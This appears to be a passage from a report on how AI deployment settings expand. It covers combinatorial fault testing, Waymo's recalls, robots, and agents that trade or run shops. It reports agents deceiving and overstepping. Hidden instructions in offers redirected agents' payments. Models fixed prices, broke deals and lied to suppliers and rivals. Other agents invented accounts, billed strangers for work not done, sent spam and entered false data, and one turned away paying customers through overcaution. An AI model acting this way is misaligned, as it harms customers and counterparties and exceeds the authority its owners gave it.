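In the 2024 study, new job titles tended to appear where inventions had extended what an occupation could produce, and where demand had grown. Inventions that replaced workers' tasks did not lead to new titles. If AI mainly replaces tasks, it may create few new jobs for people. But Autor and colleagues thought it quite plausible that such inventions create new tasks for machines. Those tasks would expand the range of AI settings, but the study's data could not measure them, so the best historical record of new work leaves out the part that matters most for AI.

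### Most software faults need only a few factors

A huge number of combinations is a problem for testers only if failures depend on the whole combination, and in ordinary software they seldom do. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo asked how many conditions must coincide to trigger a failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when set to both high power and 20 minutes, the failure depends on two conditions.

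Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with detailed enough records, testing every pair of conditions would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. The US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn worked, later extended this research. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures across thousands of reports involved at most six variables.

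This greatly reduces the number of tests needed, because one test covers many small combinations at once. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible states. Each test covers 4,845 sets of four inputs, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate that around 20,000 well-chosen tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. NIST describes testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

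The company with 20 tools benefits in the same way. If no failure depends on more than two tools and a level of permission, the company can test 67 sets of three tools that together include every pair, instead of all 1,140 sets. Testing each at all four levels of permission takes 268 tests instead of 4,560. Adding a 21st tool creates 760 more possible settings but requires only 12 more tests, so growth in combinations would hardly matter to testers, whatever its exponent.

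### Does this hold for language models?

Testers have begun to assume that most failures in language models come from interactions among a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with deep learning more broadly, identifies this as an assumption of combinatorial testing. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that people now assess language models with these methods. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, includes tests of all four-way combinations as one of the baselines for its own method. But using combinatorial testing doesn't show that its assumption is true.

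Some agent failures required only a few conditions. The deletion of Summer Yue's email took three: the ability to delete, a very large inbox, and an instruction that compaction could drop. The agent that gave away a Social Security number needed only a sensitive thread and a request to forward it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tested how twelve features of a model's surroundings affected how often it took unsanctioned actions, and found that goal conflicts and threats to the model made them more common. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varied five features, including how firmly the software resisted when an agent tried to use a tool it shouldn't. These studies suggest that a few features can matter a lot, but they can't show that other features don't matter, since the researchers had to choose which ones to test beforehand.

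Choosing the features is hard. A microwave has dials for power and time, but nothing marked the size of Yue's inbox as a factor. The number of factors that a failure needs also depends on how testers divide up the situation. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives an example from systems that answer questions about pictures. If testers treat the altered picture as one factor and the altered question as another, covering all pairs means running every altered picture with every altered question. If they split each alteration into its type and severity, they have four factors and can cover all pairs with far fewer tests, but they may miss a failure that needs three of the four.

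Language models also misbehave only some of the time. The microwave fails whenever its two conditions are met, so one test under those conditions is enough to find the fault. If a failure appears in 35 of every 100,000 runs, the rate OpenAI found for calculator hacking in ordinary chat, a tester would need about 8,600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating all 268 of the company's tests that often would take about 2.3 million runs. The rate is presumably higher in conversations that invite the behaviour, but testers would have to know which conversations those are.

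Kuhn and colleagues warned that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. An agent with a memory is software of this kind. If it can receive ten types of message and the order of the last five matters, there are 100,000 possible histories.

Researchers could check the few-factor finding directly by taking several hundred recorded agent failures, removing the conditions one at a time, and counting how many each failure needed. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to expect that most agent failures need few factors, but not that testers will have listed all of those factors.

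The Ariane 5 rocket shows why the list matters. Its software failed because the rocket had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and a number conversion in the program could not handle the larger value. A single condition triggered the fault, but testers who had covered every combination of the speeds that Ariane 4 reached would still have missed it, because the new rocket's speed was not among them.

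## Robots and driverless cars

Robots have to deal with factors that a chat model never does, such as speed, weight, weather and wet floors, so they could widen the range of settings more than any new software tool. Driverless cars have the longest record of planned expansion. The companies that run them add one kind of condition at a time, and in the United States they must report safety defects to a regulator.

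### How a general model moves a body

Most new robot models start out as models of pictures and text, which can already recognise a mug and make sense of "put the mug in the sink". Developers then train them further on recordings of robots at work. People make many of these recordings by steering a robot through a task, which pairs what the cameras saw at each moment with the movement that came next. The trained model can take new camera images and an instruction and produce the next short stretch of movement. The robot carries it out, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the mug is in the sink. π0, a model that the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, could produce up to 50 movement commands a second.

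The version of Gemini Robotics that Google DeepMind introduced in September 2025 controls a robot with two models. One analyses the scene, plans the steps and can search the web, while the other turns each step into movement. If somebody asks the robot to sort rubbish, the first model can look up the local recycling rules and instruct the second to use the right bin.

Beneath the model, a separate layer of ordinary control software limits speed and force and stops an arm before it hits someone. Engineers can test this layer on its own, because it works the same way whatever the model produces. But it contains no information about the task, so it won't stop a robot from gently placing a metal bowl in a microwave, which breaks no limit on speed or force. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a two-legged robot falls over when it cuts power to its motors.

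### Demonstrations and real use

A video of a robot folding laundry shows only that the robot did it at least once. It may have taken many attempts, or a person may have been steering the robot off camera. Some companies sell remote operation by a person as part of the product. When 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned for its own staff to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

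Factory work is better evidence of deployment. Figure, another humanoid maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This was real production work, but nearly all of it took place in one setting, where the robots loaded the same parts into the same machine for months. The number of robots a company ships is therefore a poor guide to the range of settings, because a thousand robots that load the same part add only one setting, while a single robot in a family home might encounter dozens.

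Driverless cars are much further along than robots. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, issued two recalls in November 2026 that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo has said its cars drive over 4 million miles a week with no human at the wheel.

### Expansion by plan

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it to drive in, such as location, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A first version might cover one suburb in dry weather at up to 45 miles per hour. The car should not drive itself outside those conditions. Agents that work on computers seldom have such explicit limits. For example, Summer Yue's email agent was fit only for small inboxes, but nobody had written that limit down.

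Waymo extends its operating domain in steps, starting with closed-course trials and moving to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In November 2025 it became the first robotaxi company to offer rides on freeways (Transport Topics, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*). In September 2026 it began opening Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public, bringing its total to 14 cities by Compton's count (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it started serving San Antonio's airport and, in one week, added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

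By mid-November Paoletto counted 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 "operating areas", with freeway rides in five of them. The total depends on whether one counts cities or operating areas.

### The failures that surfaced

The failure around school buses came from new software rather than a new place. Waymo's cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this failure before. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, in a filing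 published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars received 12 citations before Waymo finished installing a repair in mid-November, but there were no collisions.

The repair may not have worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was in place. That is less bad than it sounds, because the faulty software was on the road for about two months before the repair was complete, and about a year passed afterwards. Even if the repair prevented 80% of violations, more would probably have happened after it than before. The later violations might also have a different cause, in which case Waymo fixed one type of failure and left another that looks the same to bystanders.

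Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. This system works when one light fails. During the power cut the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but according to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the requests formed a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park.

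Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem, because it arises only when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo responded with an update to let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". If that means the cars ask for help less often, as seems likely, Waymo removed a bottleneck by reducing human checking.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo shrank its cars' operational design domain as a first remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company excluded more of the weather and locations in which a fast road might flood, and was still developing a final remedy.

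Freeways have caused the most persistent trouble. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and improved how the cars responded to closures. But on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway service again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

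That repair also failed. In the new recall documents, Rivers found eight more closed-lane incidents that occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get round police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The company suspended all freeway rides the same day but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

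The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal describes a car that followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and then there was a collision. Unlike the freeway problem, this one already had a software fix when Waymo filed the recall.

### Did new conditions bring new kinds of failure?

Some failures did come from new settings. Closed freeway lanes could cause trouble only once the cars drove on freeways. But the school-bus failure appeared on familiar streets after a software change, much as calculator hacking appeared in ordinary chat with a new model. The power cut also happened in a city where Waymo was well established, though the number of junctions that failed at once was new.

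New cities seem to have caused less trouble than new conditions. None of these recalls involved a problem specific to a newly opened city. Crash rates also vary much less between cities for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. On Waymo's safety page, the rate of crashes with any reported injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles for the cars, and from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco for human drivers. This is some evidence that what the cars learn in one city carries over to the next. It isn't conclusive, because recalls leave out minor local problems and the page gives rates for only five areas, none of which opened recently.

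The number of failure classes on this list is debatable. The five look different, but in each of them something temporary overrides the normal use of the road: a stopped bus, a dead signal, a flood, a row of cones or an officer's hand signal. Some of the causes also look related. At the school bus and in at least some of the freeway incidents, the software put one aim (getting out of the way, or avoiding another hazard) ahead of a rule that should have come first. In the flood, the car had detected the water. So part of the difficulty was choosing what to do rather than seeing what was there.

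Waymo has fixed these failures one at a time, which suggests either that they have separate causes or that the company has not found a way to remove a common one. A common cause would be better in the long run, but until it was removed, failures that seem unrelated would keep occurring.

It is also hard to tell whether each expansion brought fewer new failures than the last, because the expansions overlapped and five failures in about fourteen months are too few to establish a trend. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* called the June recall the company's sixth, so the two in November would bring the total to eight. That count doesn't help much, because the June recall and one of the November ones concern much the same problem.

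Failures can also take months to appear. Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025, and the first construction-zone incident in its account came the following April. Someone reviewing the rides after three months might have concluded that freeways had caused no new kinds of failure.

Driving more miles also turns up rare events even when the domain stays the same, as we would expect from Heaps' law. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, a situation that arises once in 50 million miles occurs about every 12 weeks. An average person would need more than 50 lifetimes of driving to encounter it, based on the comparison of mileage with human lifetimes in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Even if Waymo stopped expanding, its cars would still encounter situations that hardly any human driver has seen.

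### Serious harm per mile

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Over that distance, the company reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses peer-reviewed methods and crash reports that the law requires.

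The table shows how the comparison has changed across successive releases of the data. The figures are percentage reductions relative to human drivers, and each row includes the miles in the rows above it. The first row comes from a peer-reviewed study described in eWEEK's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|
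| 56 million | 85% | – | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The apparent steady improvement in the first column of results is based on very few crashes. With only three serious ones, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the cars may have been this safe all along. The last column is based on far more crashes and has stayed at 82%. Because the totals are cumulative, this means that the most recent 100 million miles were also about 82% better than human driving. Serious harm per mile stayed very low while Waymo expanded, but the figures do not clearly show it falling.

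Waymo's cars have plenty of room to improve on rear-end crashes, an ordinary kind of accident. They had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, including those where someone else drove into a Waymo.

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has not yet driven far enough on freeways for a statistical test. It therefore leaves out freeways, where California found an "imminent hazard". It doesn't separate out deaths, which are too rare to compare at this mileage. It also includes hardly any driving in snow, because the cities in the data get very little. Denver is snowier, but its first winter of public service has barely begun.

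The number of ways a fleet can fail is a different measure from the number of injuries it causes. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases, so those failures add nothing to the injury figures, although a car driving at speed among road workers could kill someone. Injuries can also come from familiar hazards. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, in a case federal investigators are examining. Children near schools are among the first hazards anyone would list. A company can therefore run a fleet that is much safer than human drivers and still keep discovering new ways for it to fail.

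### Is the human world a bounded one?

People who favour humanoid robots often argue that the range of physical settings is bounded. People build stairs, door handles, shelves and tools for the human body, so a robot with a similar body should be able to use them all and should eventually encounter few unfamiliar places. The related claim that one universal interface could end the expansion of deployment settings also applies to software.

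The argument has some experimental support. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in homes where it had collected no training data. The model did better as its training data covered more homes, and at about 100 homes it performed roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This suggests that homes have enough in common for training in some to help in others.

But this experiment measured success at common chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, and rare situations matter more for safety. Waymo's cars handle ordinary driving extremely well but still run into trouble with cones and floods. Roads are also about the most standardised spaces people share, with painted lanes, uniform signs, a legal code and licensed drivers. A home has none of these, and a robot there may encounter a toddler, a dog, a gas hob left on, a rug that slides, or medicines that someone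 has moved. Even a finite list of such hazards allows too many combinations to test.

A household robot's failure is less likely to kill someone than a car's, because the robot moves slowly, weighs much less and can often pause for ten seconds without causing a crash. The risk is higher if the failure involves a hot pan or a frail person on the stairs. Factories and warehouses fall between homes and roads, because the owner can adapt the building to the robot by fencing off an area, marking the floor or keeping visitors out. These changes give the robot something close to an operational design domain, which helps explain why so much humanoid work begins there.

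Waymo also has advantages that a household robot maker will lack. It owns all its cars, records which software each is running, collects their sensor data and can call in staff when a car gets stuck. When flooding became a problem, it could change that same day where and when the whole fleet drove. A company that sells robots to families could also send out a restriction, for example by barring its robots from stairs or hot stoves. But it would often see less of what had gone wrong, since few people want a company to keep video from their bedrooms, and some customers would have bought the robot for the very chores the restriction ruled out.

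## Agents that trade with each other and run businesses

When two agents trade, each is part of the other's surroundings. A seller might behave differently once it has worked out how much the buyer can spend, whereas a wet road doesn't change because a driverless car is coming. An agent that runs a whole business also has to deal with customers, suppliers, staff and the law. Trade could therefore widen the range of settings even if no new tools appeared.

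### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a sales manager has her AI assistant buy 40 notebooks for a client event, and the stationery shop also uses an agent.

She starts by giving the assistant authority, for example to spend up to $300 on notebooks that arrive by Friday. The shop needs proof of this, or she could refuse to pay and say the assistant acted without her permission. The assistant then looks for sellers (called discovery), perhaps in a directory where agents describe what they offer. Next it negotiates, asking whether the shop can print a logo and what 40 copies would cost. The shop's agent replies with an offer that lists items and prices, and the assistant accepts by sending payment. If the notebooks arrive with the wrong logo, the two agents' owners will probably have to step in to settle the dispute.

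Several protocols, meaning shared rules for how programs exchange messages, cover parts of this process. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the first five in the table. Companies introduced the other two in 2025.

| Protocol | Developer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | An agent's use of tools, such as a shop's catalogue |
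| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Messages between agents |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Messages between agents, in a lighter format |
| Agent Network Protocol | Open-source developers | Secure messages between agents with no central operator |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google and partners | The owner's permission, and payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout between an agent and a shop |
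| x402 | Coinbase | Small automatic payments for web services |

Under AP2, an agent's owner cryptographically signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy, so nobody can change it unnoticed. The mandate could show whether the sales manager authorised $300, but not whether her assistant chose badly within that limit. People still settle disputes about bad choices through refund policies, card companies and courts.

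### How much of this is live

Agents already buy from ordinary shops. ChatGPT began taking orders for some Etsy sellers in September 2025, though the customer had to confirm each one. There is much less public evidence of agents buying from other agents. Stein recorded growth in payment tools, but that shows what agents could do rather than what they bought. Support for a payment protocol is even weaker evidence. More than 60 organisations helped develop AP2, and any of them could have done so without processing a payment.

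The consultancy McKinsey forecast in October 2025 that agents could handle $3–5 trillion of retail sales worldwide by 2030. By contrast, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with a turnover of just over $4,000, one of the few well-documented markets in which agents did both the buying and the selling of real goods.

There are also open marketplaces, such as the one described in Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, where any agent can sell services to any other. The site tested how often 16 AI models that extract facts from web pages made up a fact the page did not contain. They did so 70.7% of the time without an instruction not to guess, and 20.2% of the time with one. Chatbots have long made up facts too, but a person who asks for a price may notice that the answer looks odd, while an agent that buys the answer may place an order based on it.

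### Ten kinds of agent, 45 pairs

Ten kinds of agent that trade with each other form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh kind adds 10 pairs and 45 groups of three. Roles increase the number further, since an agent that buys well may sell badly. Ten kinds make 100 combinations of buyer and seller if agents of the same kind can also trade with each other.

A tester can usually choose which tools to give an agent, but not which other agents it will meet or when their owners will change them. In a group of three, two sellers can also agree on a price at the expense of the third party, which cannot happen in a pair.

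This count has the same weakness as the count of tool combinations. An assistant that can deal with one polite restaurant can probably deal with the next, so most pairs will add no new failures. The number of failures depends on how many different kinds of behaviour the counterparties show, such as bluffing, stalling or hiding instructions in an offer.

### What agents do as shoppers

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. In the larger version, 100 customer agents each look for a meal among 300 invented Mexican restaurants, which also have agents. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The customer's agent can search, send messages, receive messages and offers, and pay, while the restaurant's agent can answer and make offers. The simulation doesn't include refunds, so it doesn't cover disputes after payment.

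Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the dishes. Fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dishes cost $20 on average, an $18 meal at a restaurant that meets every requirement scores 40 − 18 = 22, and a $15 meal at a restaurant without the requested parking scores 0 − 15 = −15.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the agents were given the three best-matching restaurants. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did worse, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet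 4.

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and the third offer hardly ever. This does no harm when the offers are equal, but if real agents behave this way, a restaurant will gain more from answering quickly than from serving better food. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit partly explains the trouble with long lists, since a longer list makes an early offer more likely to be a poor one.

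They also had some restaurants cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating restaurant. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was among the models most prone to accepting the first offer, and in some tests it did so every time. A company that tested it only for security would have missed this. Hidden instructions are a familiar problem for any agent that reads outside text, but a tendency to accept the first offer can matter only when an agent has to choose between offers. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers better.

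Anthropic tested AI agents in a market for its employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then haggled on Slack with no human involvement. In one run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times. In two of those runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

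People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was. People with Haiku did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance with so few people.

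That failure comes entirely from the counterparty. Haiku followed its instructions and closed reasonable deals, and a test of Haiku alone would have found nothing wrong. Two other problems have more familiar causes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, after an interview of under ten minutes that gave it little information. Another invented a story about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog.

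### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business, provided the physical labour.

Claudius lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. These failures all involved setting prices or holding stock, so they could not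 have come up in chat. But Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave the discounts because chat training encourages models to give people what they ask for.

Two other failures had less to do with shopkeeping. Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also came to believe it was a person and promised to make deliveries wearing a blue blazer. Nobody established what caused this, though the length of the run may have contributed.

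Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes changes meant to fix the shop's problems. Anthropic replaced the model running the shop with newer ones, first Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius records of what each item had cost, a customer database and a web browser, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thinks the checking procedure was among the changes that helped most.

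Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all of the revenue from a sale, while discounts gave up only part of it. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and so having the same blind spots. The agents also failed in a new way, sometimes chatting all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions.

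Other failures came from giving models trained to give advice the powers of a manager. Claudius and Cash were ready to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and offered $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's new chief executive.

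Part of the improvement came from a drop in testing rather than from the repairs. Anthropic noticed that its staff had grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts and that attempts to break it had slowed down. The number of new failures found each month would therefore have fallen even if many remained. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt after they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

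### Simulated shops with rivals

Andon Labs also runs shops in simulation, where it can repeat the same test with each new model. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, some of them dishonest, negotiates by email, and pays $2 a day for the site. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported a figure of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6.

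The Arena version adds competitors at the same location, who can email each other. The rest of the job stays much the same, so the change isolates the effect of competition. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, which is impossible without rivals.

This failure can return after it has been reduced. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found some of the old tactics again in Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote, planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

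Claude Opus 5 followed in the summer and earned more in the Arena than GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, citing TechCrunch. After breaking a deal with Kimi K3, it kept quiet for a week while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored customers who were owed one.

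A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Both results could be right, because a price war is a different setting from Anthropic's standard audits. The models may also treat the Arena as a game, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business. The creators of a rival test, which The Decoder describes, say that a supplier played by an AI can reward promises a real supplier would dismiss. That could encourage bluffing, though it wouldn't explain the cartels. Price-fixing, which can lead to prison, is also more serious than bluffing about cheaper quotes, which human buyers do routinely.

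### Real shops and real losses

Doing well in a simulation has not yet led to profits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the agents running its real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In April 2026 the company also opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm.

An agent called Luna runs the shop. It chooses the stock, sets prices, deals with suppliers and hires staff, while people greet customers and fill shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Early on it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done so sooner, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed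 a reminder (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It set up electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon's Hanna Petersson blamed the model's limited memory, which no longer held its older orders. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on one-off setup costs (Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, citing the Associated Press). In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

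An agent lost track of something it had been told or had done in three failures that look different: the excess gloves, the forgotten lateness policy and Summer Yue's deleted emails. If they share this cause, better memory would fix all three. This favours the view that new settings mostly reveal causes of failure that already existed.

Other experiments gave models money and left them alone. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a small app business for 24 hours and earned no new revenue. The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) found that they also earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it turned to worse misconduct, billing strangers more than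 $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, set stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had to offer easy refunds and could not contact strangers to find customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, but Astra came first because it spent little and sold nothing. Astra turned away paying customers because it read the rule on 24-hour delivery too literally. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one.

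Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to build a business, and many human founders would also have lost money. But Astra's win shows a problem with judging agents by profit. A model that does almost nothing has few chances to misbehave, so the most cautious agent can look like the safest one as long as nobody needs it to sell anything.

### From AI-assisted to AI-managed

In an autonomous organisation, software makes most of the decisions a manager would make, over a long period, without a person approving each one. Real cases vary in how autonomous they are.

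| Who decides | Who holds the money and can step in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People, with AI drafts | The same people | The sales manager's first assistant |
| AI, but people approve supplier payments | The company that owns the shop | Project Vend, phase two |
| AI, including hiring and stock | The AI company that owns the business | Andon Market and the Stockholm café |
| AI, with hardly any human work | The company running the test | Make Me a Million-Bench |
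| AI, with no human owner | Nobody | None of the cases here |

The third row is gaining examples. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and has an agent running them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. These results are much better than those of Andon's shops, but the businesses already had revenue when the agent took over, and the figures measure revenue rather than profit. According to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026), a service called NanoCorp promises anyone a small business that runs without human involvement, including a website, product, payments and sales emails.

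Demand is harder to judge than supply. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, some of these settings will disappear once they stop attracting publicity. A service that lets thousands of people start an AI-run business cheaply would matter more, even if most of the businesses failed.

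### Can software run a company with no people in it?

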